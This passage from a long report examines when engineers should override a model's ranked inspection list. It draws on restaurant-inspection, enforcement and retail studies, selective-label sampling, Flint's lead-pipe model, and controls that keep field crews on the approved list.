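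The city's data team took the top restaurants from each ranking, shuffled them into a single list for each inspector and asked the inspectors to work down it. The inspectors knew that the data team had added restaurants it considered likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked them. They inspected 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists. The study's main comparison covers restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20.

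| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Elaborate algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants picked only by an algorithm had over 70% more violation points than those picked only by the inspectors. The elaborate algorithm did no better than the simple one, which a clerk could reproduce in a spreadsheet. The sample was small, though, and the data are compatible with an advantage of about four points for either algorithm.

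Inspectors went to 58% of the restaurants that only they had picked and to fewer than 30% of the algorithms' picks. Nearly every inspector favoured their own choices. They also skipped 70% of the restaurants that more than one method had ranked highly, although these turned out to be the worst.

By a rough calculation, inspectors might have found about 40% more points if they had followed the algorithms' rankings. Leaving aside restaurants that several methods picked, they made 171 visits to their own choices and 57 to the algorithms', and found about 1,830 points. If they had used the same 228 visits for all 205 of the algorithms' choices and 23 of their own, they would have found about 2,570. This assumes that the algorithms' choices they skipped were as bad as the ones they visited. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had visited only the top of the algorithms' rankings,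 but they acknowledge that the skipped restaurants may have been much cleaner.

### Why the inspectors departed from the list

After the pilot, city staff asked the inspectors why they had overridden the ranking. Their most common explanation was that the list ignored distance. That would be a legitimate reason, but it doesn't fit their routes well. Glaeser and colleagues found that an unvisited restaurant from an algorithm's ranking was often closer to the inspectors than the one they went to next.

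The researchers also checked whether the inspectors had other good reasons to override the rankings. The inspectors' picks had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, against 165 and 153 days for the two algorithms' picks, a difference that could be due to chance. The inspectors' picks had slightly fewer violations at every level of severity, so the inspectors weren't passing over many minor problems to find a few serious ones. They also weren't choosing more popular restaurants, where a problem could make more people ill.

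The choices fit the inspectors' rules of thumb somewhat better. People involved in the pilot reported that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood, and older or cheaper restaurants. The restaurants that only inspectors picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 for the simple algorithm's picks and 1.7 for the elaborate one's. Most of the other differences were small. Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation because the inspectors didn't know about the algorithms. Personal ties to owners are also unlikely because the city moved inspectors to a new district every two years. Much of what the inspectors did therefore looks like plain disagreement, even though they attributed it to access.

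Some of the inspectors' reasons may have been better than the data can show. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) notes that inspectors may care about fairness as well as the number of violations. The algorithms were more likely than the inspectors to target restaurants with ethnic cuisine, which some inspection departments are wary of doing. Past violations can also reflect how strict the last inspector was. The published paper concludes that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve other objectives, but without improving the outcome. If inspectors had recorded a reason for each departure, the city could have checked every claim about distance against a map.

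Boston kept experimenting with targeted inspections for a few years, then dropped the programme and returned to its old system.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments. All of them left inspectors considerable authority over priorities, and some had run pilots with data. The 2022 draft, which covers 29 departments, reports why managers value discretion. One manager said restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, and two departments said discretion helps prevent burnout. But in one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of inspectors never used them. A department can therefore lose most of a model's benefit even if no one intends that.

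### Managers who did better than an algorithm

A field experiment in Peru suggests the opposite. For *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with the country's environmental enforcement agency, whose legal analysts prepare sanctions against companies. The agency had a backlog, and cases expire if analysts take too long. Managers had always assigned cases to analysts. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm to assign them instead, using each case's complexity and deadline and each analyst's available time, and giving analysts similar workloads.

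The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Managers assigned cases to 39 analysts, chosen at random within each economic sector, and the algorithm assigned cases to the other 56. By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases assigned by managers and 37.8% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León, who had expected the algorithm to help, estimated that it lowered the completion rate by 5 percentage points. The evidence is fairly weak, since a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the algorithm had no effect. The fines and appeals showed no sign that the managers' analysts had worked faster by doing lower-quality work.

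This is probably because managers knew who could handle a difficult case. Under the managers, a case on an experienced analyst's list was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one on a less experienced analyst's list. Under the algorithm, the gap was 3 points and could have been due to chance. The algorithm's disadvantage also seemed to come mostly from complex cases, although that result was not statistically significant in a slightly different version of the analysis.

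The agency also tried a milder use of the software, showing analysts a suggested completion date for some cases. This raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León didn't test an algorithm whose assignments managers could override, the arrangement closest to a reviewed inspection list. The managers' task may also have been easier than usual, because they had fewer analysts to find cases for. The agency had just hired dozens of temporary staff, so knowing who was good at what was probably more useful than it would be in a settled team.

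The managers in Peru knew things about their analysts that weren't in the agency's data. The inspectors in Boston were mostly making predictions about restaurants, and a simple average of past violations gave more accurate predictions.

### Overrides that helped with some products and hurt with others

A US car parts retailer used software to flag slow-selling products for removal from its stores, and its buyers rejected more than half of the suggestions. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested these overrides in a year-long trial of over 30,000 products, in which some stores followed the overrides and a random selection of others ignored them. They report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) that the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

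That average combined two opposite effects. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the overrides raised profit by more than 23% on products new to the market and lowered it on older ones, which made up most of the stock. New products have no sales history for software to learn from, but buyers hear about them from suppliers. Similarly, a newly installed type of pump has no failure history, but an engineer may have heard about its faults from the manufacturer or another operator.

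In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let staff change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm instead of changing the algorithm's decision. Profit rose by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. This gives some support for correcting an asset's record and rescoring it, where possible, rather than moving the asset up or down the list by hand.

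### What restaurants and case files can show about machinery

These studies show that people with the authority to depart from a list often do, that their explanations can differ from what they did, and that their overrides help most where they have information the software lacks. None of the studies involved an engineer inspecting a machine, but the findings probably apply to maintenance too, because they concern people's habits and knowledge more than the thing being inspected.

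Nobody can tell from the Boston data how often an engineer's override is right. Restaurant inspectors find some violations almost anywhere, so they get frequent feedback, and past inspections are a good guide to the next one. In the invented network, only 2% of assets have a defect, and crews may never have inspected most assets. But an engineer may also have physical evidence, such as a vibration reading or a corroded joint, that is more specific than a belief about seafood restaurants. That could make engineers' overrides better than the inspectors'.

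The Peruvian result is about assigning people to jobs, not choosing which jobs to do. In maintenance, it applies most directly to the planner or crew supervisor who knows which technician can diagnose an old transformer. An operator could let the model influence which assets crews visit and still let that person choose the crew. The outcome in Peru was whether analysts finished on time, and finishing a case late is less serious than a burst gas main.

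### Replacing the 20 lowest assets on the list

An operator has to measure its own engineers' overrides. Suppose the engineers in the invented network replace the 20 lowest-ranked of the 100 listed assets with 20 that they choose themselves. The 20 assets they remove have 2 of the list's 24 defects.

| Invented network | Defects in the top 80 | Defects in the last 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's list | 22 | 2 | 24 |
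| Engineers' 20 hold 4 defects | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| Engineers' 20 hold 1 defect | 22 | 1 | 23 |

Coverage rises from 60% to 65% if the engineers' choices include 4 defects, and falls to 57.5% if they include only 1. Random picks from below the cut-off would find 0.17 defects on average, so even an engineer group that finds 1 does about six times better than chance and clearly knows something about the network. In that case, though, the model's choices for those 20 places are still better than theirs.

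One cycle gives little evidence of which case the operator is in. If the engineers' picks had the same 10% chance of a defect as the assets they replaced, the engineers would still find 4 or more defects about 13% of the time, and 1 or none about 39% of the time.

A bigger difficulty is that the operator wouldn't know about the 2 defects it missed, because no crew visits the removed assets. The engineers' 20 choices should be compared with the 20 lowest-ranked assets they replaced, which would have had a yield of only 10%. But the operator would see only that the engineers' 20 had a yield of 20% (4 out of 20) and the remaining 80 had a yield of 27.5% (22 out of 80), and might wrongly conclude that the engineers had made the list worse. To make the right comparison, the operator needs crews to inspect some of the removed assets anyway.

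The car-parts retailer got its comparison by ignoring randomly chosen overrides. An operator of pipes or power lines shouldn't do that with assets engineers add to the list, because it would knowingly leave a reported problem uninspected. It can instead pay for a few extra visits to assets they remove. It has to choose these at random, since engineers would probably pick the ones they already had doubts about.

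### Scoring overrides by ground

Suppose the engineers replace the 20 lowest-ranked assets on the list in each of five cycles, adding 100 assets in total. The hypothetical results, sorted by the reason for each override, might look like this.

| Ground for adding the asset | Assets added | Defects found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact the model lacks | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Wrong record | 15 | 4 | 27% |
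| Undervalued consequence | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| Access or bundling | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Plain disagreement | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| All grounds | 100 | 18 | 18% |

In each cycle, crews also visit five of the removed assets, chosen at random. They find 3 defects in these 25 visits, a yield of 12%. The engineers' choices seem to have improved the list, and nearly all of the improvement comes from facts and corrected records.

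Yield is the wrong measure for two of the grounds. Inspections added because a consequence was undervalued can find fewer defects and still save more money, as a ranking by risk can. The operator should score them by the losses avoided, using failure costs that somebody other than the engineer has checked. Bundled visits save crew time, so their score should include what crews did with that time. If 20 bundled inspections freed enough time for ten more visits with a yield of 10%, those visits found one defect in addition to the two in the table.

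For plain disagreement, yield is the right measure, and 5% is less than half the 12% from the removed assets. But 20 assets, each with a 12% chance of a defect, would produce one defect or none about 29% of the time, so this could still be bad luck. The 12% is also uncertain, since it comes from 3 defects in 25 visits and the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An operator therefore needs several years of results, or more visits to removed assets, before it can say much about any one ground. For the same reason, it shouldn't use these scores to rank individual engineers, who might each make four or five such overrides a year.

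How a removal can be checked depends on the reason for it. The engineer removed the asset at rank 12 because its record was wrong, and a colleague can usually confirm that by reading the replacement report, without sending a crew. If the engineer simply disagreed with the ranking, only an inspection can show who was right. Even if 30 such inspections found no defects, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the 3/*n* rule. Deferrals are easier to score because a crew inspects the asset when the deferral ends. The operator can count how many deferred assets had a defect by then and how many failed while waiting.

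The operator should also have someone read the evidence behind a sample of overrides. If half of the "facts the model lacks" are entries like "known bad area", the 33% in the table combines overrides based on real facts with overrides based on hunches, and the figure for real facts alone is probably better.

### When to widen discretion and when to narrow it

Letting engineers override the ranking is justified when they have information the model doesn't and the assets they add are better choices for inspection than the ones they remove. Both are most likely for new equipment, for types of asset with poor records and after a recent change on site. In these cases, an operator could reasonably reserve more visits for the engineers' choices. The operator should always let an engineer add an asset because of a specific safety report, whatever the asset's score.

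An operator has better reason to narrow engineers' discretion when overrides made on a particular ground keep finding fewer defects than inspecting the removed assets would have, over enough cases to rule out bad luck. A high override rate isn't a reason, because the engineers may be correcting a bad model, and restricting them would leave its errors in place. Suppose engineers added 200 assets out of plain disagreement with the model and 5% had defects, while 12% of the removed assets had defects after a similar number of visits. The operator would be missing about seven defects for every 100 such overrides, and could limit them to three assets per cycle. Banning them would find slightly more defects, but the operator would never learn whether the engineers' judgement had improved or the model had got worse.

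The override record gives the model owner an easy way to find improvements to the model, which should make some overrides unnecessary. If engineers cite technicians' reports ten times a year and usually find a defect, the model owner should try adding those reports to the inputs. If engineers keep raising the same failure cost, that cost is probably wrong for other assets too.

Flint, Michigan, abandoned a model for finding lead pipes, in effect overriding every entry on its list at once. A decision of that size needs at least as much evidence as removing a single asset from the list, and a named person should have to record the reason for it.

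## Checking the assets the model ranked low

An operator that records every override still learns nothing about the assets that neither the model nor the engineer chose. In the invented network, the crews' 100 reports would look the same whether the list missed 16 defects or 160.

### Why the misses stay hidden

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as whether an inspection finds a defect. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant will miss the court date only if the judge releases them, so nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have turned up.

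Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, which they call verification bias. If doctors order a definitive scan only for patients with a suspicious blood test, they never learn how many of the other patients were ill, and they may misjudge the blood test's accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns the diagnosis of heart patients, traces verification bias to a 1983 paper.

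Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using differences in judges' leniency to evaluate a model. Lenient judges release more defendants, so researchers have more known outcomes to check the model's decisions against. An operator could do something similar if one district had spare crews and inspected down to rank 300 while the others stopped at rank 100. But the districts would need similar assets, and the operator would still learn nothing about assets below rank 300.

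Statistical corrections can sometimes make up for missing inspection results by giving more weight to inspected assets that resemble uninspected ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections assume every case had some chance of selection. A fixed cut-off breaks this assumption, because the asset at rank 1,500 has no chance at all. Overrides are also a problem because an engineer may add an asset after hearing a noise that isn't recorded in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer in such cases only by assuming that the recorded data explain the selection well enough. Without that assumption, it gives a range. D'Amour (2025) reports in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that methods are improving. For an inspection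 list, though, it is simpler to send crews to some of the low-ranked assets.

Missed defects can also affect the next list, because the model owner retrains the model on what crews found. Suppose 300 of the 1,900 unlisted assets are old valves with poor records, and 12 of the 16 missed defects are in these valves. If the model owner treats every uninspected asset as healthy, the training data will show a defect rate of zero for these valves, when the true rate is 4%. The retrained model ranks them low again, and crews don't inspect them for another cycle. Leaving uninspected assets out of the training data avoids this error, but the model still has no inspection results for these valves.

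### How a small difference grows

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed what happens when a model keeps learning from visits it selected. They imagined one police officer, two districts, and an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

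Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in the first district and 11% in the second. The first should get about 48% of the visits and the second 52%, but nearly all the balls in the urn eventually have the second district's colour, and the officer goes almost nowhere else. If the two rates are equal, the split of visits depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the officer never learns that the districts are alike.

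Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so including them weakens the feedback loop, but it doesn't remove it. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, the busier of two districts should have received 61% of the visits. It received all of them when the model learned only from crimes that police discovered. If reported crimes counted as much as discovered ones, the formula Ensign and colleagues derived gives about 66%. That is much closer to 61%, but it assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

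Failures and public complaints can reveal problems in assets that the model ranked too low to be listed for inspection. People will notice a burst main flooding the street, whatever its rank. The operator should always count failures among unlisted assets, because the count is a minimum for the number of problems the list missed. But a slow leak under a field may go unreported for months, and inspections are supposed to prevent failures, not follow them.

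The urn model probably exaggerates the danger for most maintenance models. It learns only from the number of crimes found in each district, whereas a maintenance model can learn about an uninspected pipe from inspected pipes of the same age and material. The feedback loop is most likely in groups of assets unlike any that crews inspect, such as the old valves.

Ensign and colleagues also found a correction, in which the model ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in a district if the officer goes there 90% of the time. The model can instead keep every finding but give less weight to those from likelier visits. Both methods need every district to have some chance of a visit, and assets below a ranked list's cut-off have none.

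### Drawing a low-rank sample

A low-rank sample is a set of inspections drawn at random from the assets below the cut-off. The planner should use software to draw the sample. If the engineer picks the assets, the results will measure the engineer's judgement, which is useful for scoring overrides, but they won't show how many defects the model misses. If a crew can't reach a sampled asset, the planner should record the inspection as missing instead of substituting an easier one, because hard-to-reach assets may be in worse condition.

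Random inspections find very few defects. Suppose the operator of the invented network uses ten of its 100 visits for the random sample and skips the ten lowest-ranked assets on its list. The bottom 20 assets on the list contain two defects, so the operator misses about one defect per cycle. Ten random inspections among 1,900 assets with 16 defects find an average of 0.084 defects per cycle, or about one every twelve cycles.

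Random inspections also measure a low miss rate poorly. After twelve cycles, crews have made 120 of them, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that they have found none of the 16 defects below the cut-off. If they have found none, the 3/*n* rule lets the operator be 95% confident only that the defect rate there is under about 2.5%, or some 47 assets. With 47 missed defects, the list's coverage would be 34% instead of the true 60%. If each cycle takes a year, this result also takes twelve years to obtain, and the network ages in the meantime.

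Inspecting ten random unlisted assets per cycle is much better at revealing a serious failure of the model than at showing that it misses nothing. If a tenth of the unlisted assets had defects, ten inspections would find at least one 65% of the time, and thirty over three cycles would do so 96% of the time. An operator could reasonably pay for a small random sample to detect such failures, provided nobody presents a few clean cycles as proof that the model catches every defect.

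### Sampling some groups more heavily

The operator can learn more from the same ten visits by concentrating them on the groups where the model is most likely to be wrong. These are usually groups with poor data, such as new equipment, assets without usable records, or a network recently bought from another company. In the invented network, crews could visit eight old valves and two other unlisted assets per cycle, chosen at random within each group. They would find a defect about once every three cycles. The table shows a typical result after twelve cycles.

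| Unlisted assets | Number | Actual defects | Random visits | Defects found | Assets each visit represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old valves | 300 | 12 | 96 | 4 | 3.1 |
| All others | 1,600 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Total | 1,900 | 16 | 120 | 4 | |

The results need weighting because crews visited a far larger share of the valves than of the other assets. Without weighting, four defects in 120 visits is a rate of 3.3%, which implies 63 defects among the 1,900 assets, about four times the true number of 16. The correct method multiplies each defect by the number of assets its visit represents. All four defects were in valves, where each visit represents about 3.1 assets, so the weighted estimate is about 12.5 defects, reasonably close to 16.

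This split of visits gives a poor estimate for the other 1,600 assets. One defect in those 24 visits would have added 67 to the estimated total. Even with no defects found, up to about 12% of the group, or nearly 190 assets, could have them. An operator that wants an estimate for the whole network should divide the visits more evenly, while one that wants to find the model's weak spots should send more of them to the valves. In both cases, the model owner should store each asset's chance of selection with its result, because retraining needs the same sampling weights.

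The other reason to sample a group more heavily is that a failure would have severe consequences, as with gas mains beside schools. If only 40 of these mains are left off the inspection list, random sampling makes little sense, because crews could inspect four per cycle in rotation and cover them all in ten cycles.

### Flint's records and first digs

Operators rarely find out what a model missed. The city of Flint, Michigan, is an exception because it eventually dug at almost every address with an active water account, including many that a model had ranked low. In April 2014 the city began taking its drinking water from the Flint River without treating it properly. The water corroded the service lines, which connect homes to the water mains, and lead got into the supply. The city then had to find and replace the lines made of lead or galvanized steel.

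Flint's service line records were on index cards and old maps. Michigan Public's *Flint now knows where 4,000 lead service lines are* (2016) reported that records were missing for more than 11,000 homes. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the records with what crews later found. Of 1,489 homes recorded as having copper lines, about a quarter had another material in at least part of the line. The error rate for all copper records was probably lower, since crews mostly dug where they expected lead.

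The researchers built a model that gave each home a probability of having a hazardous line. Like the Syracuse model, it used gradient boosting. A second statistical layer adjusted the estimates by neighbourhood. In neighbourhoods where crews had dug little, it relied more on the citywide pattern. The most useful inputs were the home's age, value and location.

The early digs in Flint made hazardous lines look more common than they were. Officials chose the first 36 homes because they had high lead levels in the water or because pregnant women or young children lived there, and 33 had hazardous lines. In the next phase, 165 of the first 171 excavations found lead, although the records had suggested only 40% would. Abernethy and colleagues called these homes "cherry-picked" and realised that they could infer little from them about the rest of the city. In late 2016, partly from such digs, the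 researchers estimated that Flint needed 20,600 to 37,100 replacements. The final total was about 13,000. Some of the difference arose because the early estimate had to allow for unoccupied homes, which made up about a third of the city's homes.

To get a more representative picture, the researchers suggested hydrovac inspections, in which a truck loosens the soil with a water jet and sucks it up to expose a small part of the pipe. One inspection cost as little as $250, compared with $2,500 for an excavation that found only copper. At that price, checking first saved money wherever the chance of copper was above 10%. City officials gave the researchers wide freedom to choose the homes, and the researchers took some representative samples and picked other homes of particular interest.

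Abernethy and colleagues used simulations to compare several ways of choosing homes. One sends most crews to the homes with the highest scores and the rest to random homes. Their preferred method gives uncertain homes a higher chance of selection and then weights the results to account for this. It mostly picked homes with about a 70% chance of a hazardous line, because inspecting a home with a 99% chance adds little information. In the simulations, 98% of the homes that crews visited for a replacement needed one, though some later accounts of such models could give readers the impression that this was a field result.

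Hydrovac trucks couldn't dig through pavement, so 20–25% of inspection attempts failed. The small holes they dug sometimes exposed copper but missed lead further along the pipe. Quick checks on a sample of low-ranked assets can miss defects in the same way.

### The change of contractor

At the end of 2017, Flint hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, to run the programme. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint from The Atlantic, describes a poor handover. The firm signed its contract on 28 December, almost three months after its work was due to begin, and never overlapped with the earlier team. Its project manager, Alan Wong, said he had received only a map of predicted lead. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said they had offered scores for every address and that Wong had not answered five of his emails.

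The city also had its own reasons to dig elsewhere. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward, and residents complained when crews dug at a neighbour's house but not at theirs. Crews therefore excavated whole blocks, including homes that the model had rated safe. Wong doubted that residents would trust a computer's prediction that their pipes were copper. Weaver stopped the hydrovac inspections and required full excavations after crews found the lead that those inspections had missed.

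These aims were defensible. People with copper pipes got certainty, and the city avoided favouring some wards, but families with lead pipes waited longer. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46 (4%). In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, they dug at only 163 homes and found lead at 156 (96%).

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the city with local partners and won a settlement in 2017. In February 2019, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the two sides agreed that the city would go back to using the model. The city had to dig at up to 5,200 high-probability addresses before any others, with limited exceptions, and report its progress every month. The federal court adopted the change in March.

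### What the published hit rates count

Hit rate and yield both mean the share of visits that find a hazardous line. Published accounts give a hit rate of either 70% or about 80% for the period when the model was in use, and about 15% for 2018.

The first two figures count different visits. Schwartz told Michigan Public (2019) that 80 to 82 of every 100 homes the city visited to replace a line needed a replacement. The 70% comes from Route Fifty's count of all homes inspected up to the end of 2017, in which 6,228 of 8,833 had their lines replaced. Abernethy and colleagues' data show a similar gap. Up to September 2017, the average hit rate for replacement visits was 81.2%, but crews had replaced lines at only 4,419 (68%) of all 6,506 homes they had checked. The 6,506 figure includes hydrovac inspections, many of them at homes where nobody had planned a replacement.

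The 15% is also a share of all the homes crews explored (1,567 of 10,531), so it should be compared with the 70%. On its website, BlueConduit, the company that now sells the model, compares it with the 80%, which makes the difference look larger.

### Testing the comparison

Even comparing 70% with 15% isn't a fair test of the model, because crews in 2018 were choosing from a different set of homes. Later totals show how much the sets differed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) counts 26,106 excavated homes and 9,736 replacements by October 2020. Crews dug at the last address in the summer of 2026, and Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) gives the state's final figures of about 31,930 excavations, 11,600 replaced lines, and 1,380 lead lines that crews cut and capped. Subtracting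 each total from the next gives a rough history.

| Period | Homes dug | Hazardous lines | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 71% |
| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| To October 2020 | 6,742 | 1,941 | 29% |
| To August 2026 | 5,824 | 3,244 | 56% |
| Total | 31,930 | 12,980 | 41% |

By the end of 2017, crews had removed almost half of the hazardous lines. About 6,750 remained, so even a perfect list of 10,531 homes would have had a hit rate of only 64%. The realistic limit was probably much lower, because many of the lines found after October 2020 must have been at homes that crews couldn't have dug in 2018, either because the owner refused or because the home was vacant. Without those lines, a perfect list could have had a hit rate of 33%, and a random order would have had a hit rate of about 20%.

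The 2018 programme did somewhat worse than chance, which fits the decision to dig so much in wards with little lead. The 15% comes from a programme that spread its work across the city for other reasons, after an earlier team had already dealt with many of the worst areas, so it doesn't measure what engineers achieve without a model.

The 70% wasn't due only to the model either. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions influenced the choice of homes for replacements less than the choice of homes for hydrovac inspections, because replacements involved more politics and logistics. Officials also knew that older homes were more likely to have lead, and the pilot had a hit rate of 92% before the researchers became involved.

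Comparing homes within the same year is a better test. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, list the five voting precincts where crews dug most in 2018. From earlier data, the model predicted hazardous lines at about 300 of the 1,565 homes dug there, and crews found about 130. AECOM had in effect inspected a large, though not random, sample of low-ranked homes. In two of the precincts with the highest predictions, crews found hazardous lines at all 64 homes where they dug. The model's ranking held up well, but its probabilities for the five precincts were too high, as one might expect of a model trained on homes that officials had often picked because they expected lead.

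The 2019 figures support the same conclusion. An MLive article that BlueConduit reposted puts that year's hit rate at 64% for homes on the model's list and 3% for other homes. The same programme dug at both groups of homes, so depletion can't explain such a large gap. The 3% also shows that some low-ranked homes had hazardous lines, which a city that dug only at listed addresses would have left in the ground.

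That early success didn't last to the end of the list. NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019) reports about 21,000 digs and 8,000 replacements by March 2019. Combined with the court's figures, this gives a hit rate of about a third for the next 5,100 or so digs. The rate normally falls as crews move down a list, and these digs also include unlisted homes. But anyone who budgeted for a 64% hit rate would have run short of money.

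### Who supplies the evidence

The researchers who built the model founded BlueConduit in 2019, and the university helped fund the company, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*. Webb and colleagues' comparison appeared in 2020. NRDC also had an interest in the outcome because it had gone to court to make the city use the model. These interests don't make their figures wrong, but a buyer should look for supporting evidence from people who gain nothing from a sale.

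Some of that support exists. In a 2018 court filing, Schwartz estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. According to the table, whose final count comes from the state, crews found 5,185 after mid-December. This is a good result for the model, although his estimate may not have covered exactly the same homes. The 2018 excavation data were also public, so others could check the precinct figures.

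Other claims are less well supported. BlueConduit says excavations confirmed hazardous lines at about 50% of Flint's homes, but NRDC's count in March 2019 was 38% and the final figure is 41%. The company also says its model saved tens of millions of dollars by avoiding unnecessary digs. Webb and colleagues assume $5,000 per replacement and $3,000 per dig that finds copper, so removing one hazardous line costs about $22,000 if 15% of digs find one and $6,300 if 70% do. The saving lasts only if nobody ever digs at the remaining homes. Flint did dig at them and found copper at 18,950 addresses, so the model's main benefit there was that the city removed lead sooner.

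### Homes the city wanted to leave out

In 2020, Flint asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan to let it skip digs in most of University Park and Smith Village, two neighbourhoods with 180 homes, because it believed the houses were too new to have lead lines. The court refused. Crews had already dug at eight homes there, and three had needed new lines. Elsewhere, two of 100 homes that the records dated to 2000 or later had turned out to have lead. The low ranking came from the city, as the model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the 180 addresses.

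Eight homes are too few for a reliable estimate, but finding three hazardous lines among them was enough to refute the claim that digging would be futile. The court held that the likelihood of finding lead determines only how urgently the city should dig at a home, not whether it must. Most operators have no settlement that obliges them to inspect everything eventually, but they could still set a maximum time between inspections for low-ranked assets, as PHMSA does for its pipeline inspections.

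Among Flint's later digs, the highest hit rate came from homes that may not have been on any list. CBS News reports that the settlement didn't cover vacant homes and let owners refuse. In PBS's *Flint removes thousands of lead pipes in major milestone*, the activist Melissa Mays says that the city found 3,200 addresses it had skipped. The last 5,824 digs, which probably include many of these addresses, found hazardous lines at 56% of homes, well above the city's average. The court and the state may have counted addresses differently, so the exact figure is uncertain. An operator that draws its low-rank sample only from ranked assets would miss such homes. Operators should also compare the ranking with an independent inventory, such as billing accounts or site maps, and sample the assets that appear only in the inventory.

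## Making sure field work follows the approved list

An engineer's review affects the network only if crews carry out the list the engineer approved. Months can pass between the approval and the last inspection, and during that time planners, contractors and landowners influence where crews go. An operator that never compares the approved list with the completed work may wrongly believe it is prioritizing inspections by risk.

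### How a list changes on its way to the crews

Crews usually start a cycle with jobs left over from the previous list. Finishing them often makes sense, for example if a permit has just arrived, but they come from an older ranking, and each one uses a visit meant for the new list.

Crews also depart from the list when they can't reach an asset. A crew that finds a locked gate will probably inspect something nearby instead of wasting the afternoon. One swap does little harm, but high-risk assets are sometimes also the hardest to reach, and swaps then tend to replace them with lower-risk ones. Contractor pay and inspection targets can make this worse. A contractor paid per inspection earns more from quick, accessible jobs, and a manager who has promised 100 inspections can reach that number without inspecting the 100 assets on the approved list.

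The model owner may also rerun the model halfway through the cycle. If the planner switches to the new ranking, crews will visit assets that no engineer has reviewed. The switch can also erase the engineer's overrides. In the invented network, the engineer added the asset at rank 640 by hand, so a new list wouldn't include it.

Suppose the engineer approves visits to 100 assets: the model's top 99 except the one at rank 12, plus those at ranks 104 and 640. By the end of the cycle, crews have made 100 visits.

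| Rank in the invented network | Approved | Visited | Not visited | Visited without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 21–50 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| 51–100 | 49 | 45 | 4 | 0 |
| Below 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 18 | 18 |

The contractor can truthfully report 100 inspections, 82 of them of assets on the list. But crews missed eight of the 19 highest-ranked assets. If a quarter of the 18 missed assets have a defect, roughly the rate for the whole list, crews miss four or five defects and find almost none in the assets they inspected instead. The number of missed defects is probably higher, because defects are more common near the top of the list.

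### Controls between approval and field work

The planner should save the approved list with its date, the model version and the engineer's name, and nobody should be able to edit that copy. Rerunning the model then produces a new list that needs its own review. The saved list goes out of date, so the operator has to decide when to replace it, perhaps twice a year and after any serious correction to the data.

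Changes to the frozen list need approval from a named person or a small group. Approval has to be quick, or crews who find a gate locked will decide for themselves what to inspect instead. The operator could approve one substitution in advance, such as the highest-ranked unvisited asset the crew can reach that day, and require a phone call for any other change.

Each departure from the approved list needs a recorded reason, as an override does. The record should distinguish assets crews couldn't visit from assets someone chose not to visit. If a locked gate keeps a crew from inspecting an asset, the missed inspection counts as a deferral and needs an expiry date like any other.

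Finally, the operator should report completed work by risk band, as in the table. The report should also include the column of missed visits, because a contractor could visit only high-ranked assets and still skip the most dangerous ones.

### Three rankings for one year's work

PG&E had few of these controls in 2020, when it was clearing trees along its power lines in California. A risk ranking was supposed to determine where the crews went, as with a ranked inspection list.

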